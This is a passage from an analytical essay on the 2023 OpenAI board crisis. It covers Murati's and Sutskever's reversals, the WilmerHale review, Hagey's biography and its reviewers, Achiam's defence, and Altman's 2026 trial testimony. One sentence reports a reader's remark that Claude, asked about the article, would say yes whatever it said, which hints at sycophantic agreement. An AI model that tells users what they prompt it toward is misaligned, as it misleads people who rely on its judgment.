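Murati turned against the directors because of their silence. Hagey writes that she and the other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes. The directors could not fully answer without revealing to the others in the room how much of the evidence had come from Murati, who could have solved the problem by disclosing it herself.

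Murati learned the directors' reasons before the end of the weekend. In texts that became trial exhibits, she told Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". At the trial, she complained about the quality of the explanation. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*, she said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

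Toner called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive", and said she seemed uninterested in telling her staff how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati would not stay on as interim chief executive unless the directors could legitimise what they had done, and Toner thought she failed to see, perhaps wilfully, that her own support would have legitimised it.

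Murati's messages show her working hard for Altman's side, though she may have looked "passive" to the directors. Field counts 78 texts between her and Altman in 14 hours, from Sunday evening to Monday morning. Murati told him the board wanted a new chief executive that night, called Emmett Shear a "rando twitch guy", and hoped Nadella could "help undo this". She then became the first to sign the employees' letter, which protested, among other things, that the board had replaced her. On Monday she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the directors were close to resigning, and she asked Nadella for public support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to Google or Musk.

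### Why they signed

Murati told the court that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that the board had not followed a process she could trust. These concerns explain her conduct better than a sudden change of mind about Altman would. She had sent her 2022 list to Altman himself, asking him to behave differently, which fits her claim that she wanted a better-run company and not his job. But Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". She may have taken part in those talks without ever deciding that he should go, but the directors understandably assumed that she had.

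She gave a similar explanation to Bloomberg's Emily Chang in a June 2026 interview. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reports her saying that the company would have "imploded" without her involvement. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI would have "imploded" without Altman's 2023 return, ex-CTO Mira Murati says* (2026) reports that she credited Altman's return instead. The two versions are similar, since her involvement consisted largely of getting him back. She added that she should have pushed harder for information, a better transition plan and more transparency. That comes fairly close to conceding part of Toner's point, though Murati could reply that the directors had not given her much of a plan to support.

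Sutskever changed sides for much the same reason. He had not expected the employees to cheer, as Hagey wrote, but he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. By Monday 20 November most of them were threatening to leave, and he announced that he would quit too unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). In the deposition he said he withdrew his support for the firing "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed".

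Sutskever also disagreed with the other directors over what to do next. That weekend they held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about it, that the others were a lot more supportive, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. The talks ended almost at once over practical obstacles. Toner disputes his version, and Mowshowitz finds her denial highly credible in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony*. But Sutskever's unhappiness is evidence about his own state of mind, whoever proposed the merger. He also recalled Toner saying that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

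It seems more likely that Sutskever reversed course because he had badly misjudged how the staff would react than because he wanted to protect his money. A text from Lightcap implied that Sutskever's vested shares were worth about $4 billion at the time, and a collapse would have wiped out much of that. Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about losing his equity. People don't always judge their own motives well when billions are at stake, but he had voted to fire Altman while holding the same shares.

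Neither Murati nor Sutskever withdrew the complaints that had led to Altman's firing. Sutskever told the jury in May 2026 that the conduct he had described was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence. Murati testified that she continued to have problems with Altman after his return because he put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear. When Chang asked whether she still trusted him, she avoided the question.

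## 2024 to 2026: how OpenAI, Altman and others answered

OpenAI gave its official answer to the former directors a year before Hagey's excerpt appeared. In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. In March 2024 the company announced that WilmerHale had concluded that the old board acted within its "broad discretion" when it dismissed Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new directors said they had full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board.

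### The WilmerHale review

According to OpenAI's published summary, the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives. The lawyers blamed the firing on a "breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman. They found that the directors had acted fast, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. The directors expected his dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, told reporters on a call that the old board had acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024).

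The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is not an acquittal, since a board can reasonably dismiss a chief executive over conduct that does not force it to. The summary also states that the old board's announcement, which said Altman had not been "consistently candid", "accurately recounted" the directors' decision and their reasons. So WilmerHale did not think the directors had invented a pretext. But the summary does not address whether they were right that Altman had misled them, and it gives no example of anything he told them.

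Critics later objected that WilmerHale had produced no written report. At the time, OODA Loop wrote as if a report existed and OpenAI had declined to publish it. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that the lawyers had briefed the special committee several times. The difference matters because a confidential document can surface later, as Sutskever's memos did, while spoken briefings leave outsiders very little to check.

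The committee was also not ideally placed to judge Altman, because it belonged to a board that had taken office as part of the deal for his return. He later testified that he had insisted on new directors who "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, was still a director when Taylor announced that "we have unanimously concluded" Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. D'Angelo knew the old board's evidence as well as anybody, and he apparently accepted that conclusion.

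OpenAI announced governance changes on the same day, including a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. It did not link them to the old board's complaints, but they look like sensible responses to a venture fund in the chief executive's name and to executives who feared being identified.

### "We only participated in two"

Shortly before *The Optimist* came out in May 2025, Altman posted on X about the forthcoming books on OpenAI and himself. He wrote, "We only participated in two," and added that no book would get everything right but "these two authors are trying to". An interview carried by CCStartup identifies the two as Hagey and the technology writer Ashlee Vance. Altman left out Karen Hao, whose critical history of the company, *Empire of AI*, was due out the same day as Hagey's biography. Hao says OpenAI promised for months to cooperate with her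 and never did. She told Big Think that Altman's post brought her book a lot of attention.

This was an odd endorsement. The excerpt, which said Altman had lied to one director about another, had been out for two months, yet he counted Hagey among the authors who were trying to get things right. His target was evidently Hao, so the remark should not be read as a confession, but he did not point to any error in Hagey's account. Neither he nor OpenAI appears to have publicly answered the excerpt's specific claims about the GPT-4 enhancements, the legal department or McCauley when it came out. The former directors responded mainly through their depositions, which support most of what Hagey wrote about them.

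Hagey gave her own reading in interviews that spring. On the podcast Intelligent Machines, she traced the firing to "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board" and to particular occasions when the directors felt misled. According to the podcast's own summary, TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, she described Altman as a "fantastic salesman" whose real gift is raising money, and as "so much fun to talk to". According to a description of another interview, on Audioboom, Altman's move from calling for AI regulation to making money set off the conflict with the board, which then cited management problems and his tendency to "bend the truth". That description may simplify what she said. Her excerpt gives much more space to the management problems and the alleged lies than to any quarrel over commercial strategy.

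She also explained the staff revolt in terms of money rather than loyalty. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $90 billion, and they stood to make "millions of dollars each". Altman was the person investors trusted, so employees figured their equity would be worthless without him.

### Was it about safety?

The excerpt's opening encouraged one of the misreadings, that the firing was a plot by people who feared AI. It describes a dinner in mid-November 2023 where Peter Thiel warned Altman that such people were taking over his company. In Mowshowitz's retelling, Thiel claimed that they had convinced half of OpenAI and would end up destroying it. He blamed effective altruists and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Meanwhile, the directors were holding what Hagey calls "secret video meetings".

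Mowshowitz accepts that the conversation took place. He thinks it had nothing to do with the firing, except that such warnings may have made Altman paranoid enough to lie to the board and go after Toner. This exception matters more than he suggests, because if Altman tried to remove a director out of fear of her ideas about AI, then ideology did help cause the crisis, though on Altman's side. But Thiel's dinner came too late to have started the campaign against Toner, which was already under way in October.

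Some facts support the safety reading. Of the six incidents that McCauley accepted under oath as reasons for the firing, four concerned oversight of safety. WilmerHale found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. McCauley's list and this finding are compatible, because a complaint about a safety review need not be a complaint about a dangerous product. Nobody has shown that the directors thought GPT-4 Turbo was unsafe or that they wanted to slow the company down. They objected that Altman had told people untrue things about the reviews or had kept quiet about a breach.

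Mowshowitz is right that honesty was the central issue. A director who learned that auditors had approved one set of accounts, after the chief executive had said three, would be just as alarmed, whatever she thought about human extinction. But he goes too far when he calls the safety story entirely false. Much of what Altman allegedly misreported was about safety, and the board could not do its job of making sure that powerful AI benefited humanity with bad information about safety.

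Mowshowitz also argues that if the excerpt is accurate, either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they are "outright lying about what happened". But they could also have been entitled to fire him without being obliged to, as WilmerHale concluded, or honestly wrong about some items, because several of the memo's claims had reached them at second or third hand. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chatbot Claude, given the article, agreed that the decision looked justified and necessary from the directors' perspective. One of his readers replied that a prompt like that would get a yes whatever the article said, which seems fair.

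Writing about Sutskever's deposition later in 2025, Mowshowitz called Altman "well 'above replacement'" as someone to run OpenAI and said he would not swap him for a generic executive. He said this despite believing that Altman has a severe problem with lying and manipulation, even compared with his peers.

### Was it about the board's competence?

Many people read the excerpt mainly as a story about directors who were bad at corporate politics. Mowshowitz considers this a distraction because those directors are gone and Altman still runs the company. The board's clumsiness explains why Altman came back, but not why four directors wanted him out.

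Still, some of the board's mistakes affect how credible its case is. It dismissed Altman without first putting the allegations to him. The directors may have had good reasons for secrecy, but nobody tested the accusations against his answers in 2023, when memories were fresh and he might have been able to produce a message or a name.

The firing might have failed even with better execution. Mowshowitz believes it would have worked if the directors, Murati and Sutskever had explained their reasons from the start. He may be right. A clear list of examples would have given employees something to weigh against Altman's popularity. But it would not have changed the share sale, and an employee about to receive millions of dollars from it might have believed the memo and still signed the letter.

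### Achiam's defence

The most useful defence of Altman came from Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who had opposed commercialising the company's work in 2019. In a thread two days after Altman's return, Achiam (2023) disclosed a financial interest in OpenAI. He wrote that when he told Altman in front of colleagues in 2020 that releasing a product was a terrible idea, Altman took him seriously and asked for his advice.

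Achiam had always found Altman candid, but he could see how disputes arose. He wrote that Altman understands other people's positions and can "talk about them fluidly", and that they sometimes mistake this understanding for a commitment. Achiam thought that when Altman says he agrees in principle, he means only that, and that plenty of people miss the distinction.

This explanation is an alternative to the charge of lying, and it fits some of the complaints quite well. Sutskever and Pachocki could each have left a sympathetic conversation with Altman believing that he had put them in charge of research. It fits much less well for statements about what somebody else had said or done. A listener cannot easily mistake sympathy for a claim about what the legal department had ruled or what McCauley thought of Toner.

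Achiam's argument about safety has a similar gap. He credited Altman with making the public aware of AI by releasing it, and defined safety as "a negotiation between stakeholders about acceptable risk". He added that people can take part in that negotiation only if they know what is going on. The directors were stakeholders too, and they complained that they didn't know what was going on.

He wrote the thread before any of the detailed allegations were public, and said that he had signed the employees' letter because the board "did not make a case, at all". He did not change his mind when the allegations came out, and after Sutskever's deposition he predicted that history would find Altman "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". By then he was OpenAI's head of mission alignment, but he had recently criticised some of the company's legal tactics, so he was not simply repeating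 its position. His confidence rests on his own dealings with Altman, however, and he acknowledged in 2023 that he had not been party to Altman's other dealings.

### What reviewers made of the book

Transformer's *Book Review*, which covers Hagey's and Hao's books together, says the two "finally put the matter to rest". It calls Hagey's "brisk" and "compelling", and says the two books portray a habitually deceptive leader who is careful "to never leave a fully-smoking gun on the table". But if there is no smoking gun, a reader who trusts Altman's account of his intentions can go on trusting it, so the books do not quite settle the matter.

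Other reviewers looked at Altman's career before OpenAI. The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* points to Loopt, the location-sharing start-up he ran in his twenties. Colleagues there twice tried to persuade the board to fire him because, in Hagey's account, he pursued his own ideas without telling them. His investors stood by him. Publishers Weekly mentions another grievance at Loopt, a 2009 allegation that he had helped former colleagues illegally reverse-engineer a competitor's code. The resemblance to 2023 counts against the idea that Altman's trouble at OpenAI arose only because the board was full of people worried about AI, though it doesn't show that any particular allegation from 2023 is true.

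Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls the biography a disappointment in *On Sam Altman* (2025) because it gave him no insight into Altman's inner world. This complaint is more serious than it would be for most business books because it bears on the main point in dispute. The same false statements could come from a liar, a careless man, or someone who says whatever will end an awkward conversation, and Hagey could not settle which, even after spending hours with Altman.

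### Altman on the stand

Altman answered questions about his honesty on 12 May 2026, when he testified in Musk v. Altman. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, began his cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so. Asked whether he always told the truth, he said, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not" (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). Molo then listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had all testified that Altman had lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree.

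Altman would not concede that the board had fired him for lying. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported his testimony that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust", wording close to that of the WilmerHale summary. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he added. California Insider gives a fuller version of the answer, in which he said he felt badly about the misunderstandings but that deception "was never my intent". *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he called the firing an "incredible betrayal".

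This defence concerns Altman's intent and doesn't settle whether what he told the directors was accurate. The main press reports don't include any explanation from him of why he said that the panel had approved three enhancements, or of who in the legal department had cleared GPT-4 Turbo. Molo may be partly responsible, because he spent much of his time asking broad questions about character. The judge reminded the jury that "lawyers' questions are not evidence", and Tech Brew reports that Altman's lawyers filed a brief objecting to Molo's approach.

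Altman made one argument about the board's motives. Asked about the charge that he had not been consistently candid, he said, "I do have doubts that was the full reason," and pointed out that "they asked me to come back the next morning" (Daily Journal, *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*, 2026). This is a fair point, since directors who were certain he was a liar should not have wanted him back within a day. But the company was in crisis by then, so their willingness to negotiate is better evidence of panic than of a hidden motive.

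Molo also asked Altman, who sits on the board that chooses the chief executive, whether he would ever fire himself. Altman said he had "no current plans to do so."

On 18 May the jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). It found that he had sued after the statute of limitations expired, so it did not decide whether the directors' allegations were true. It might not have done so even if he had filed in time, because a jury could have decided his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment without determining what Altman told his board about GPT-4.
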